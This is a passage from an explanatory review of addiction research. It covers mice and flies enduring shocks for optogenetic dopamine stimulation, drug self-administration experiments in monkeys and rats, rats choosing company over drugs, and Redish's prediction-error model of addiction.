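Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, tested whether mice would put up with pain for this stimulation. Each reward was 30 bursts of light over 15 seconds, with five pulses per burst at 20 pulses per second. That rate is close to the natural firing rate, but a natural reward doesn't produce 30 such bursts in a row. The mice could earn up to 80 rewards in a daily two-hour session, and they soon earned all 80 in less than an hour.

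After 12 days of training and three days of baseline sessions, the researchers added shocks for four sessions. Every third reward came with a half-second, 0.2-milliampere shock to the feet, and a cue warned the mouse beforehand. Of 34 mice, 23 (68%) kept earning at least 80% as many rewards as before. Ten cut back by more than 80%, and one fell in between.

On the same shock schedule, five of 22 mice kept working for cocaine and none of 13 did for sugar water. The comparison with sugar is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen a shock strong enough to stop mice from working for sugar, and the sugar group had as much food as they wanted. A starving mouse might well accept shocks for food it needs to survive.

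The mice that persisted did not seem to want the light more than the others did. Before the shocks began, both groups had worked about equally hard for it in a test that required more and more presses for each reward. In a separate batch of mice, both groups were equally quick to pull their tails out of hot water, so they did not differ in their general sensitivity to pain. But by the end of training, the mice that would later persist pressed more often during the five-second wait for the light, when pressing earned them nothing. Pascoli and colleagues interpret this as impulsiveness that developed during training.

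Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps animals weigh options, also fired more readily in the mice that persisted. Other mice that received matching numbers of shocks showed no such change, so the shocks themselves had not caused it. When the researchers used a drug to quieten these neurons, only five of 16 mice persisted, compared with 14 of the same 16 without the drug. The drug sessions came first, so extra experience may explain some of the increase, but five of 16 (31%) is also well below the 68% that persisted in the original group.

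*Drugs of abuse*, a summary from NCCR-Synapsy, the Swiss research programme behind this work, describes the group's 2018 follow-up, in which 60% of the mice persisted. The researchers traced the difference to the connection between the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions. This connection was more active in the mice that persisted. Reducing its activity made persistent mice stop, and increasing it caused persistence in mice that had stopped. The researchers do not know why the mice, which were genetically identical, turned out differently. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (2022), Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues later found signs of stronger connections in the dorsal striatum of mice that persisted in taking cocaine despite shocks.

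Another laboratory has since found a similar split. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 30 to 50% of the mice in each batch persisted despite the shocks. The superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps animals react to threats, responded less to the shocks in these mice. Suppressing its activity in one group raised the number of persistent mice from six of 20 to 16, while increasing its activity in another group lowered the number from 12 of 24 to seven. Both groups went through the same series of tests, so repeated exposure to shocks can't easily explain why the numbers changed in opposite directions.

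Together, these experiments suggest that persistence depends at least as much on how the brain handles punishment as on how strongly it is rewarded. Mwenda, Nadel and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine dips during unrewarded actions promote punishment-resistant reward seeking*, provide more evidence that a bigger reward signal does not fully explain persistence. Altering the hormone estradiol over a long period made female mice more resistant to punishment. It deepened the dopamine dips that followed unrewarded actions but did not raise the peaks that followed rewarded ones. Imitating those dips with light made mice of both sexes resistant sooner.

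### Choosing between light and fat

An animal that endures a shock for dopamine stimulation may still not give up a natural reward for it. In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) let mice choose between two levers. One delivered a drop of a tasty fat solution, and the other stimulated their dopamine cells with light. The mice were not short of food.

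When the light came in only two bursts, 27 of 68 mice preferred fat, 28 had no clear preference and 13 preferred the light. The researchers then gave 27 mice the 30-burst version used in the earlier experiments. Fourteen switched to preferring the light, seven had favoured it all along and six still preferred fat. Whether a mouse prefers direct stimulation to fat therefore depends heavily on the dose.

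Another 27 mice all initially preferred the long stimulation. When the light carried a risk of shock, 18 switched to fat and nine continued to prefer the light. This is a better test of compulsion than the lever alone, because mice that stopped pressing for light could press for another reward. In the older test, which offered no alternative, 52 of 124 mice kept pressing for light despite the shocks.

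The experiment also bears on the idea of addiction as an unbounded prediction error. In trained mice, dopamine no longer surged when the fat arrived but still surged when the light did, so the idea predicts that the light's cue should have kept gaining value. The researchers gave 29 mice at least 500 more trials with the two-burst light over about a month. The dopamine response to its cue did not grow, and the mice did not shift towards the light. This is fairly strong evidence against a runaway process at low doses. It also fits earlier work by Campbell, Ra and colleagues, who found that dopamine dipped when an expected burst failed to arrive, which showed that a mouse's brain can learn to predict a direct trigger.

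Mice tended to choose light if their dopamine rose more at the cue for light than at the cue for fat. The size of the dopamine surge that the light itself produced did not predict their choices.

### Flies in an electrified maze

In *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences* (2023), Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues ran a similar test on fruit flies at the University of Oxford. During training, groups of about 100 hungry flies smelled one odour alone for two minutes, then another for two minutes while pulses of red light activated about 130 reward neurons on each side of the brain. The flies then chose between the two arms of a T-shaped maze, each containing one of the odours. The red light stayed off during this test, and the arm with the rewarded odour delivered a 1.5-second, 90-volt shock every five seconds.

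About half the flies went to the electrified arm, whether the test lasted 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Flies trained with sugar instead of light avoided the shocks more as the test went on, and after a minute they did so about as much as flies that had received no reward in training.

Flies with no preference between the arms would also have split evenly. But untrained flies strongly avoided the shocks, so the trained flies' attraction to the odour must have roughly cancelled out their aversion to the shocks. In a later experiment, the researchers separated flies by the arm they had chosen and tested them again. About half of each group went to the electrified arm, so the even split doesn't mean that half the flies were compulsive and half were not. Each fly seems to have had roughly even odds every time, whereas mice divide into those that persist and those that stop.

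The learned attraction was hard to undo. Flies still approached the odour if they had received shocks of 90 or even 120 volts along with the light during training. Pairing the odour with shocks after the light training didn't make them avoid it either.

Only about 17% of the first set of neurons that Jovanoski and colleagues made light-sensitive were dopamine cells. They therefore removed the light-sensitive protein from one group of cells after another and found that the effect depended mainly on dopamine neurons serving two compartments, β′2 and γ4, of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells.

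Activating these neurons without most of the others was enough to make flies endure shocks for two minutes, even when they were well fed. Fly strains in which the light reached only a fraction of these neurons did not endure the shocks this way. Another strain, with about 90 light-sensitive reward neurons on each side of the brain, partly avoided the shocks, so the effect depends on which neurons fire as well as how many. The researchers could not completely rule out that other brain cells contributed.

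### How reward neurons weaken punishment

Shocks normally teach flies through a separate cluster of dopamine neurons, called PPL1. Several experiments suggest that the reward neurons hold this cluster back:

- Silencing the reward neurons while flies smelled an odour taught them to avoid it. This largely failed when the researchers silenced the punishment neurons at the same time.
- After light training with one pair of odours, flies were worse at learning to avoid a different odour that came with shocks.
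- Two minutes of red light without any odour made flies less inclined to avoid shocks. The effect was still there ten minutes later but had gone within an hour.
- Silencing the PPL1 neurons directly also made flies less inclined to avoid shocks.

Two minutes of sugar had no such effect. A fly in the electrified arm therefore stays because it has learned to value the odour highly, and probably also because the shocks bother it less than usual. The maze test alone would exaggerate how much the fly wants the reward. Mice may be similar, given what Yang and colleagues found in the superior colliculus, but nobody has shown that mouse reward cells suppress punishment in the same way.

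A test without shocks gives clearer evidence of the reward's strength. The researchers paired one odour with light and another with sugar, then let the flies choose between the odours. The flies preferred the odour paired with light.

### Passing up sugar

Jovanoski and colleagues also tested whether flies starved for 20 to 26 hours would pass up food. One arm of the maze held plain filter paper and the odour that had been paired with the light. The second arm held dried sugar and the other odour. Flies without reward training mostly went to the sugar. Flies trained with sugar split evenly between the arms, and those trained with light strongly preferred the arm with no food.

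A false sense of fullness seems to be part of the explanation in the flies, though Rossi and Stutz found little sign of it in their rats. After Jovanoski and colleagues activated the reward neurons without any odour, starved flies were less interested in sugar. They conclude that the neurons signal something like fullness as well as teaching the fly what to seek.

The flies meet two of the three criteria for hijacking. The light is rewarding without providing the usual benefit, and the learned odour displaces food. But the test lasted only two minutes, and nobody measured the flies' lifespan or number of offspring. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats are still better evidence of reduced fitness.

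Normal flies rarely behave like this, which the Oxford group attributes to natural rewards activating the neurons selectively. Different subsets respond to rewards such as sweetness, nutrients, water and safety, and the fly's needs affect how strongly they respond. In recordings, hunger increased the β′2 neurons' response to sugar, and thirst increased the γ4 neurons' response when a fly drank sugar water. A wiring map of the fly's brain shows more than 1,700 neurons feeding into about 60 of these cells, so many inputs could provide such control.

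Red light makes the neurons fire together whatever the fly needs, as if it had found several kinds of reward at once. *Flies neglect food and endure shocks to seek a dopamine reward* (2023), a summary from CNCB, the Oxford centre where the group works, describes the result as a non-specific reward greater than the sum of the individual ones.

This account is plausible and explains why activating only a few of the neurons was not enough. But nobody has tested whether flies given several natural rewards at once would also endure shocks. Activating more reward neurons doesn't always strengthen the effect. Activating a group of neurons in a third compartment, γ5, along with those in β′2 and γ4 weakened the flies' learned attraction. Alcohol may be the nearest natural equivalent of the red light, since it activates a broad range of these reward neurons. In an earlier study, flies also endured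 shocks to reach an odour they had learned to associate with alcohol.

### Does a fly want the reward itself?

The Oxford researchers, not the flies, controlled the light, so this was not self-stimulation in the strict sense. The flies could also have approached an odour without any idea of what it led to. Temporal difference learning would give the odour a high value after a few large prediction errors, and a fly that moved towards high-valued smells would do everything these flies did. They may have preferred the odour paired with light to the one paired with sugar just because its value was higher. To show that flies have a particular reward in mind, researchers would need something like Millard and colleagues' test, in which rats matched each sound to the lever that had produced the same reward.

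In some experiments, the fly controls the light. Musso, Junca and colleagues (2019), in *Closed-loop optogenetic activation of peripheral or central neurons modulates feeding*, built an enclosure in which a light activates neurons in a fly whenever the fly sips food. They found that dopamine neurons of the mushroom body influence how flies feed. But the light always comes with food, so the experiment cannot show whether a fly would choose the light over food.

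*High-throughput automated methods for classical and operant conditioning of Drosophila larvae* comes closer to the mouse experiments. Whenever a larva bent to one side, light activated certain dopamine and serotonin neurons, and the larvae learned to bend that way more often. Activating only the serotonin neurons was enough for them to learn, while activating only the dopamine neurons was not, although the difference between the two was not statistically clear. An animal with a very simple brain can therefore learn an action that triggers its own reward neurons, but these experiments did not test whether the larvae would give up food or endure pain for it.

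Even for mice, it is uncertain what the animal is pursuing. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher contrasts the light experiments, which suggest that compulsive animals still make decisions, with evidence from drug studies that habit takes over. An animal pressing out of habit may have no goal. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, mice poked their noses into a port to get short bursts of light on their dopamine cells, but in a separate decision task, the same bursts did not affect their choices as a natural reward did. So an animal may work for dopamine stimulation without treating it as equivalent to food or water.

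### Small brains and large ones

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 70 million in a mouse's and 200 million in a rat's. The β′2 and γ4 dopamine neurons make up less than a thousandth of the fly's total, yet activating them for two minutes can make a starving fly pass up sugar. Direct stimulation also works in much larger brains. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys chose between two cues that predicted the same drink, and pairing one cue with light stimulation of their dopamine neurons made them value it more.

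A small brain doesn't protect an animal from this kind of capture, but the experiments can't show whether small brains are easier to capture than large ones. The 50% of flies that entered the electrified arm can't be compared with the 68% of mice that kept pressing. The flies had a single training session and a test lasting at most a minute, during which they could gain no light, while the mice had trained for more than two weeks and were still getting their reward. The shocks also differed, and the researchers chose the strength of both the shocks and the light. In the mice alone, increasing the light from two bursts to 30 reversed many animals' preferences, so a difference between species could easily reflect the dose.

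## Drug self-administration experiments

Drug experiments are harder to interpret than those that stimulate a mouse's dopamine cells with light, because a drug affects the whole body. An animal that works for a drug may also be losing its appetite, avoiding withdrawal or poisoning itself. Researchers have run drug experiments since the 1960s and have compared drugs with many kinds of natural reward. The results look contradictory at first. Monkeys with a constant supply of cocaine took it until they died, while most rats chose sweetened water over cocaine.

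### A catheter and a lever

Early researchers mostly dissolved drugs in drinking water. This worked badly, since rats preferred morphine solution to water only after injections had made them physically dependent. In 1962 J. R. Weeks described a way for rats to inject themselves through a tube in a vein. Deneau, Yanagita and Seevers (1969), in *Self-Administration of Psychoactive Substances by the Monkey*, developed a similar method for rhesus monkeys:

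1. A surgeon threads a silicone tube, or catheter, into the jugular vein until its tip is near the heart. The other end runs under the skin and comes out at the monkey's back.
2. A harness and a jointed metal arm carry the tube to a pump, so the monkey can move around its cubicle.
3. For the first few days the pump holds only salt water. The researchers count how often the monkey presses the levers out of curiosity.
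4. They replace the salt water with a drug. Each press of one lever now injects a fixed dose over 25 seconds, and the pump takes another 25 seconds to refill. The other lever sets off the same sounds but sends the drug back into its bottle.
5. If the monkey has stopped pressing, they tape a raisin to the lever. If it still doesn't take to the drug, the pump injects it automatically for up to a month, and the researchers watch for extra presses.

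The monkeys never learned to press for salt water, even with raisins, so something about the drugs must have kept them pressing. Most were also new to the drug, and the new ones that started taking it immediately could not have been escaping withdrawal.

Experiments differ greatly in how long animals can use the lever. In *Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine* (Bozarth, Murray and Wise, 1989), rats could use it for two hours a day, five days a week. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007), some rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their daily intake rose from about 7 mg to 26 mg. Deneau's monkeys had access day and night for up to 16 months.

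### Monkeys with unlimited access

The results varied widely from drug to drug:

| Drug | Monkeys that took it | Pattern | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine | Seven of ten at the higher dose, and the other three after automatic injections | Intake rose for six or seven weeks and then usually levelled off; no monkey chose to stop | Drowsy at first, then nearly normal; good health apart from infections |
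| Codeine | Four of five, and the fifth after automatic injections | Intake rose for five or six weeks, by day and night | All five died within six to eight weeks |
| Cocaine | Two of four at the lowest dose, and three others at a higher one | Binges of two to five days, then breaks of 12 hours to five days | Convulsions, muscle loss and self-inflicted wounds; death within 30 days unless the researchers limited the dose to one an hour |
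| Amphetamine | All five | Irregular, with breaks of a day to two weeks | Like cocaine but milder, with no major convulsions |
| Pentobarbital, a sedative | All five | As much as they were physically able to take | Good health and weight gain |
| Alcohol | Four of five, one of which gave up after a month | Heavy drinking-level doses, with breaks of two to four days that later grew shorter | Marked weight loss; two suffocated while unconscious |
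| Caffeine | All five, some only after automatic injections | On and off, with no rise in dose | No visible harm |

The table shows that heavy drug use and neglect of food don't always go together. The monkeys on pentobarbital struggled to press the lever for another dose as soon as they had recovered enough from the last one to try. Yet they stopped for 30 to 45 minutes every morning and afternoon and ate larger meals than average. The monkeys on alcohol hardly ate. Those on cocaine ignored raisins and candy during a binge, but ate frequently once they were too exhausted to continue.

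Of the five monkeys that died taking codeine, three died in convulsions from an overdose and the other two had seemed healthy the day before, so food had little to do with the deaths. Rapid pressing doesn't always mean that an animal wants the drug. During heavy cocaine use, all the monkeys pressed the lever that did nothing as often as the one that delivered the drug.

### Poisoning and neglect

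Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise reported a similar difference between drugs in 1985, after giving rats unlimited access to heroin or cocaine for 30 days. The rats on cocaine lost up to 47% of their body weight, and 90% of them died. The rats on heroin kept grooming themselves and didn't lose weight, so starvation can't easily explain why 36% of them died.

Another experiment gives a better idea of how dangerous cocaine itself is. The researchers divided littermates into sets of three. One rat pressed a lever for cocaine, the second received cocaine regardless of what it did, and the third received salt water. When daily sessions lasted for 80 infusions, significantly more passive rats died than littermates that had pressed the lever for the same amount. The passive rats had not given up anything to get cocaine, so the drug must have killed them through its effects on the body, perhaps including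 a loss of appetite.

Death by poisoning still reduces fitness, and unlike the waxwings that ate old crab apples, these animals had learned to work for the poison and kept coming back to it, so their behavior counts as hijacking by the definition used here. But the number of deaths is a poor measure of how rewarding the drug is, because an equally rewarding but less toxic drug would have killed fewer animals.

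The best evidence that a drug can displace food comes from a 1978 experiment by Aigner and Balster. Every 15 minutes, day and night, rhesus monkeys could choose between an injection of cocaine and 5 g of food. They chose cocaine almost every time, even as their need for food grew, and the researchers ended the experiment after eight days because they feared for the monkeys' health. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats could feed for only one hour a day, but these monkeys had 96 choices a day and could have taken plenty of both. However, cocaine suppresses appetite, so the monkeys may not have felt as hungry as they were. This false fullness is a more serious possibility here than in Rossi and Stutz's experiment, which largely ruled it out in electrode-implanted rats.

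Kearns (2025), in *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice*, describes an experiment by Elsmore and colleagues in which baboons got all their food and heroin by choosing between the two. With two minutes between choices, they took about 80 portions of each a day. When the researchers lengthened the wait to as much as 12 minutes, the baboons protected their food supply, taking much less heroin but only slightly less food.

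### Sweet water instead of cocaine

Lenoir and colleagues offered rats a choice between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats had free access to food and water in their home cages. One lever injected 0.25 mg of cocaine, and the other gave them 20 seconds at a spout of the sweetened water. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. Choosing one reward meant forgoing the other until the next trial.

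Given this choice, 94% of the rats preferred saccharin. The researchers then tried to make cocaine win:

- They raised the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. The rats still preferred saccharin.
- Cocaine took about six seconds to have a visible effect, while saccharin arrived in less than two. Delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds weakened the preference slightly but didn't reverse it.
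- They raised the price of both rewards from two presses to eight. The preference for saccharin grew stronger.
- They tested 11 rats that had taken cocaine for six hours a day. None of them preferred it to saccharin.
- They let ten rats take cocaine for an hour just before choosing. The rats used the cocaine lever during that hour, then switched to saccharin when it became available.

The rats preferred cocaine to plain water, so it was certainly rewarding. Lenoir and colleagues compared 18 earlier papers and found that cocaine also raises dopamine in the ventral striatum, a major target of the dopamine cells, much more than sweet drinks do. So a larger dopamine response does not necessarily make a reward more attractive. Pascoli, Python and colleagues found the same in mice choosing between light and fat.

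Saccharin provides no energy, so the rats that chose it over cocaine were giving up one false trigger for another, though a much safer one. Their choice therefore does not show that natural rewards beat artificial ones. The rats also preferred ordinary sugar to cocaine. Lenoir and colleagues suspect that sweet taste receptors, which evolved when sugar was scarce, respond so strongly to concentrated sweetness that it can become addictive.

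Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water to cocaine by increasing only the number of lever presses required for the sweet water. The rats chose the two rewards equally often when sweet water required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. When both required the same number of presses, the rats were indifferent only if the researchers had diluted the saccharin to less than a hundredth of its usual strength.

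The same paper casts doubt on a common way of measuring how much animals want drugs. In a progressive-ratio test, each reward requires more presses than the last, and the researcher records when the animal gives up. When tested with one reward at a time, 29 rats worked twice as hard for cocaine as for sweet water, but only five chose cocaine when both were available. Cocaine is a stimulant, and repeated doses seem to make rats press more vigorously regardless of how much they value the reward. In another group, the researchers put ten minutes between rewards. These rats worked about equally hard for both but still preferred sweet water when they had to choose.

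### Company and Rat Park

Rats will also choose each other's company over drugs. Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues tested this in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018). One lever delivered a drug, and the other opened a door to another rat. Even after many days of taking methamphetamine, the rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, according to *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary by NIDA, the American institute that ran the study. They also chose company over heroin.

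When the researchers took methamphetamine away from rats, the animals' craving grew. On the first day, males pressed for the missing drug about 15 times in half an hour and females about 25 times. Two weeks later, both sexes pressed more than 30 times. Rats that had given up the drug for company showed no significant increase.

The dopamine system may be involved in this protection. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) identified neurons that were active while rats were with younger rats. Rats would work to have those neurons activated. Company and drugs may therefore compete through some of the same circuits.

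Alcohol is an exception. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats almost always chose alcohol over company, whether the other rat was a cagemate or a stranger and whether they lived alone or in a group. In an independent experiment by Marchant and colleagues, which Kearns describes, rats chose alcohol about 80% of the time when both rewards required the same number of presses. They chose the two equally often only when alcohol required 24 presses and company required one. These rats drank the alcohol, whereas the rats in most of the other experiments injected their drugs, so its taste and calories may have been part of the attraction.

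In the best-known experiments on how company affects drug use, Bruce Alexander and colleagues in Vancouver in the 1970s compared rats in isolated cages with rats in Rat Park, a shared enclosure of 8.8 square metres that held 16 to 22 animals. Gage and Sumnall (2018), in *Rat Park*, report that the isolated rats drank more morphine solution. Alexander later wrote that rats in nearly normal conditions "have very little appetite for opiates".

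That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Bozarth and colleagues point out that dominant rats might have kept others away from the morphine, or a single rat might have drunk most of it. A graduate student in Alexander's laboratory repeated one of the experiments and did not get a statistically significant result. Khoo, in *Have we reproduced Rat Park?*, finds that nobody has directly replicated the studies, but that other research on social and enriched housing supports the general idea. Alexander's team thought the rats probably avoided morphine because of its social consequences. If so, living in Rat Park may have made the consequences of taking morphine worse for a rat without making the drug less rewarding.

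Bozarth and colleagues used catheters to try to avoid the problems with drinking. They housed some rats alone and others in groups of ten, but tested every rat by itself for two hours a day. In the first week, 63% of the isolated rats and 35% of the grouped rats took heroin more often than other rats took salt water. By the fifth week, 91% of the isolated rats and 82% of the grouped rats did so, and both were taking similar amounts. Housing did not significantly affect how much cocaine the rats took.

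Rats evidently don't need to be isolated to find heroin rewarding. But this experiment didn't recreate the choice in Rat Park, because a rat alone in a box with a lever can't choose company. Venniro's rats could choose between company and drugs, and they chose company whether or not they lived with other rats. Living with other rats seems to matter much less than being able to reach one when choosing whether to take a drug.

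### When the drug wins

Monkeys may be more vulnerable to cocaine than rats, but the monkeys usually had worse alternatives. Lenoir and colleagues note that most of the monkey experiments offered dry food with little or no sweetness, and some required ten times as many presses for the food as for cocaine. In one experiment that required the same number of presses for both, however, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a 1 g sugar pellet. A larger or more appetising portion might have changed the result.

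The wait between choices can also greatly affect how much of a drug rats take. Stocco, Purpura and colleagues (2025), in *Time to choose*, gave rats 25 choices a session between methamphetamine and food. Rats that waited 20 seconds between choices took far more methamphetamine than those that waited ten minutes. This was true of both sexes and at both doses tested. Most earlier experiments with methamphetamine had used the ten-minute wait, so they probably understated how often rats will choose the drug.

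When the waits between choices are short, methamphetamine can build up in the body and may suppress appetite, as repeated doses of cocaine do. A rat with many choices also gives up less by using one on the drug. Kearns describes an experiment that tested this second explanation by giving rats 540, 60 or 18 choices between heroin and saccharin in a three-hour session. As choices became scarcer, saccharin's share of them rose from about 30% to 70%, while heroin's share stayed low.

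Other rats in that experiment could get saccharin for three hours after each session. They showed the opposite pattern, with heroin's share of their choices rising from about 4% to 40% as choices became scarcer, presumably because they could make up for the missed saccharin later. Monkeys also choose cocaine over food more often when they will get food after the session. An animal that chooses a drug over food in a test may not be risking hunger if it has learned that the experimenter will feed it later.

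Rats are also more likely to choose a drug when the alternative takes more work. When saccharin took 32 lever presses and heroin took one, rats chose heroin about 70% of the time. They still made more than 90% of their presses on the saccharin lever, so most of their effort went towards saccharin. Delaying the alternative has a similar effect. Venniro's rats gave up drugs for company less reliably when the company was delayed or came with a shock.

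*Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* (2025) argues that rats have a strong drive for nondrug rewards, but that the conditions under which they choose can override it. This fits most of the evidence. Animals tend to choose drugs when doses are large and come quickly, and when the alternative is poor, hard to get, delayed or available later anyway. The monkeys that took drugs until they died had the drugs within reach at all times and little else to do. Wild animals rarely face such conditions. A chimpanzee at Ngogo has to eat a large amount of fruit to get a little alcohol, and can usually find other food and company nearby.

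### The minority that prefer cocaine

Some rats choose cocaine even when the conditions favour an alternative. Cantin and colleagues reviewed data from 184 rats across five years of experiments and found that 16 (8.7%) preferred cocaine to sweet water. The share was below 15% even among the rats that had taken the most cocaine, and heavy use did not significantly increase it.

Three of these rats kept choosing cocaine after the researchers had reduced their weight to 85% of normal and replaced the saccharin with sugar. Eight other hungry rats, which had not preferred cocaine before, valued the sugar about twice as highly as they had valued saccharin. The three look like genuine cases of displacement, since they passed up calories they needed. But they provide little evidence that preferring cocaine reduces fitness, because there were only three, they made just a few choices a day, and the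 researchers controlled their weight.

*Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat* (2004), by Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues, used a different method and also found that only a minority of rats became addicted. The rats poked their noses through holes to get cocaine over three months, much longer than most experiments last, according to CBS News. The researchers then tested whether each rat kept seeking cocaine when none was available, how hard it would work for a dose, and whether it would accept shocks to get one. Only a small proportion met all three criteria, and those rats were especially likely to relapse after a period without cocaine.

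Cantin and colleagues object that the method guarantees that only a small proportion of rats will meet all three criteria. A rat met a criterion if it scored in roughly the top third of the group, so no more than about a third could meet all three. If the three scores had been unrelated, only about one rat in 27 would have done so. This is a good reason to ignore the exact percentage, but it doesn't explain why the high-scoring rats relapsed more.

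These rats may not prefer drugs to everything else. Venniro and colleagues used similar addiction scores, and their high-scoring rats also gave up drugs for the company of another rat. A rat that accepts shocks for cocaine when it has no alternative may still prefer another rat to cocaine.

Small differences in the brain may make some animals more vulnerable to addiction. In *D2 autoreceptors gate vulnerability to cocaine use disorder* (2026), researchers slightly reduced the number of receptors that dopamine cells use to restrain their own activity. The mice became more prone to addiction-like use of cocaine, but their preference for sugar and their response to punishment while working for sugar did not change. They also developed no stronger preference than other mice for a place where they had received cocaine. As with the mice that endured shocks for light, vulnerability seems to depend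 on more than how rewarding the drug or light is.

### From laboratory animals to people

Self-administration experiments are good at identifying drugs that people are likely to abuse. Deneau's monkeys readily took morphine, cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol, but showed little or no interest in the hallucinogen mescaline or the antipsychotic chlorpromazine, which people seldom abuse. The method has been less useful for finding treatments. *Translational medications development for methamphetamine use disorder* (2026) concludes that animal results agree moderately well with real-world outcomes but predict them less well than laboratory tests on people do. *Taste matters* (2026) says that animal research on addiction has failed to yield new solutions.

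One reason may be that most of these experiments gave animals nothing to do except take the drug. Cantin and colleagues argue that researchers have often studied the brains of resilient rats, which take cocaine because nothing better is available, and mistaken ordinary effects of the drug for signs of addiction. They propose testing medicines on the few rats that prefer cocaine when they have a choice.

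The proportion of vulnerable rats is at least similar to that of vulnerable people. About 12 to 16% of people who try cocaine become addicted, although many of the others may never have used it heavily. A survey of American veterans by Lee Robins and colleagues is closer to the animal experiments, because it followed people who had used heroin regularly in Vietnam, some of whom had become physically dependent. About 90% stopped after returning home. Heroin had been cheap and easy to find in Vietnam, and soldiers had few other comforts there. Both conditions changed when they went home, so the survey can't show which mattered more.

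## Why natural selection leaves reward systems open to capture

Some monkeys took cocaine until it killed them, and some rats starved while pressing a lever that sent current into their brains. An animal that ignored the drug or the current would have done better, so one might expect natural selection to have made reward circuits less vulnerable. Some researchers think drugs are too new for selection to have responded. Others think drugs are ancient and animals have evolved to use them. Understanding how a drug might affect a brain that learns from prediction errors helps in judging between these views, because that effect determines what selection would have to fix.

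### A reward that expectation cannot cancel

Once an animal fully expects a reward, the prediction error falls to zero and the animal stops learning about the reward. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) proposed that addictive drugs keep the error from reaching zero. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, and nicotine and heroin raise it indirectly, whether or not the animal expects the drug. If the brain treats this dopamine as a prediction error, every dose will register as better than expected.

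Redish adds a drug term, D, to the usual formula:

δ = max(γ^d [R + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D)

The symbols δ, V and γ mean the same as in the basic formula. R is the reward the animal gets on reaching s′, d is how long it waited in s, and D is the dopamine surge the drug causes. "Max" means that δ is the larger of the two quantities separated by the comma, so it cannot fall below D.

Suppose a natural reward and a drug both have R = 1, no reward follows either of them, and the wait is too short to matter. After each trial, the animal adds a tenth of the error to the value. For the natural reward, D is 0, so its value rises to 0.1 after the first trial and 0.19 after the second, and eventually settles at 1.

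Suppose D is 0.2 for the drug. The first error is 1.2, so the drug's value rises to 0.12. It passes 1 on the 18th trial. From then on the error stays at 0.2, so the value grows by 0.02 per trial without limit. After 100 trials it is about 2.7, while the natural reward's value is still 1.

This runaway growth depends on the second D in the formula. Without it, the error would be 1.2 − V(s), which would fall to zero once V(s) reached 1.2, and the drug would just be a slightly better reward than food. In this model, then, a large release of dopamine produces addiction only if learning cannot offset it.

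In Redish's simulations, agents chose between a drug and another reward. Although the drug's D was only 0.025, the agents chose it more often after 750 to 1,000 actions than after 250 to 500. They could still choose the other reward if it was large enough. They also cut back when the drug became harder to obtain, though only about half as steeply as they did for natural rewards. By contrast, when food and heroin both became scarcer, Elsmore's baboons gave up much more heroin than food.

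Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values really grow forever and expected the brain to adjust. In another set of simulations, each dose made all rewards, including the drug, 1% less effective than before. Values then stayed finite, but the agents behaved in much the same way. In the example above, this change would make the drug's value level off at about 2.6.

Unpredictable rewards, such as those in gambling, also keep producing prediction errors no matter how much the animal learns. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* suggests that these errors may work somewhat like Redish's drug term. The comparison is limited because the drug term is never negative, while a gambler's errors are negative after a loss and positive after a win, so they tend to cancel out over time.

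### What happened when researchers tested the model

Kamin found that rats don't learn about a second cue when the first already predicts the reward, an effect called blocking. The model implies that when the reward is cocaine, some prediction error always remains, so the rat should learn about the second cue too.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007, in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, and found that cocaine did produce blocking. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, acknowledges this result and another that went against the model. In 2010 Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicted that even the smaller doses would keep raising the value of the remaining lever, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction.

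Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argued that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine keeps dopamine in circulation for longer but makes dopamine cells fire less, whereas nicotine strengthens the brief bursts that are supposed to carry the prediction error. They trained 134 rats with either food or nicotine. For ten days, some of the rats learned that a light or a tone predicted the reward, and for the next four days the other cue came on as well. The comparison rats received the first cue at times unrelated to the reward, so it could not block learning about the second. Finally, all the rats could press a lever to turn on the second cue.

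With food, rats in the blocking group made 59% of their presses on the lever that produced the second cue, compared with 69% in the comparison group, which is the usual blocking effect. With nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%, with no sign of blocking.

This result is weaker than it looks because even the comparison rats on nicotine pressed the lever little more than the 50% expected by chance. They had learned too little about the second cue for blocking to be detectable. The contrast between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

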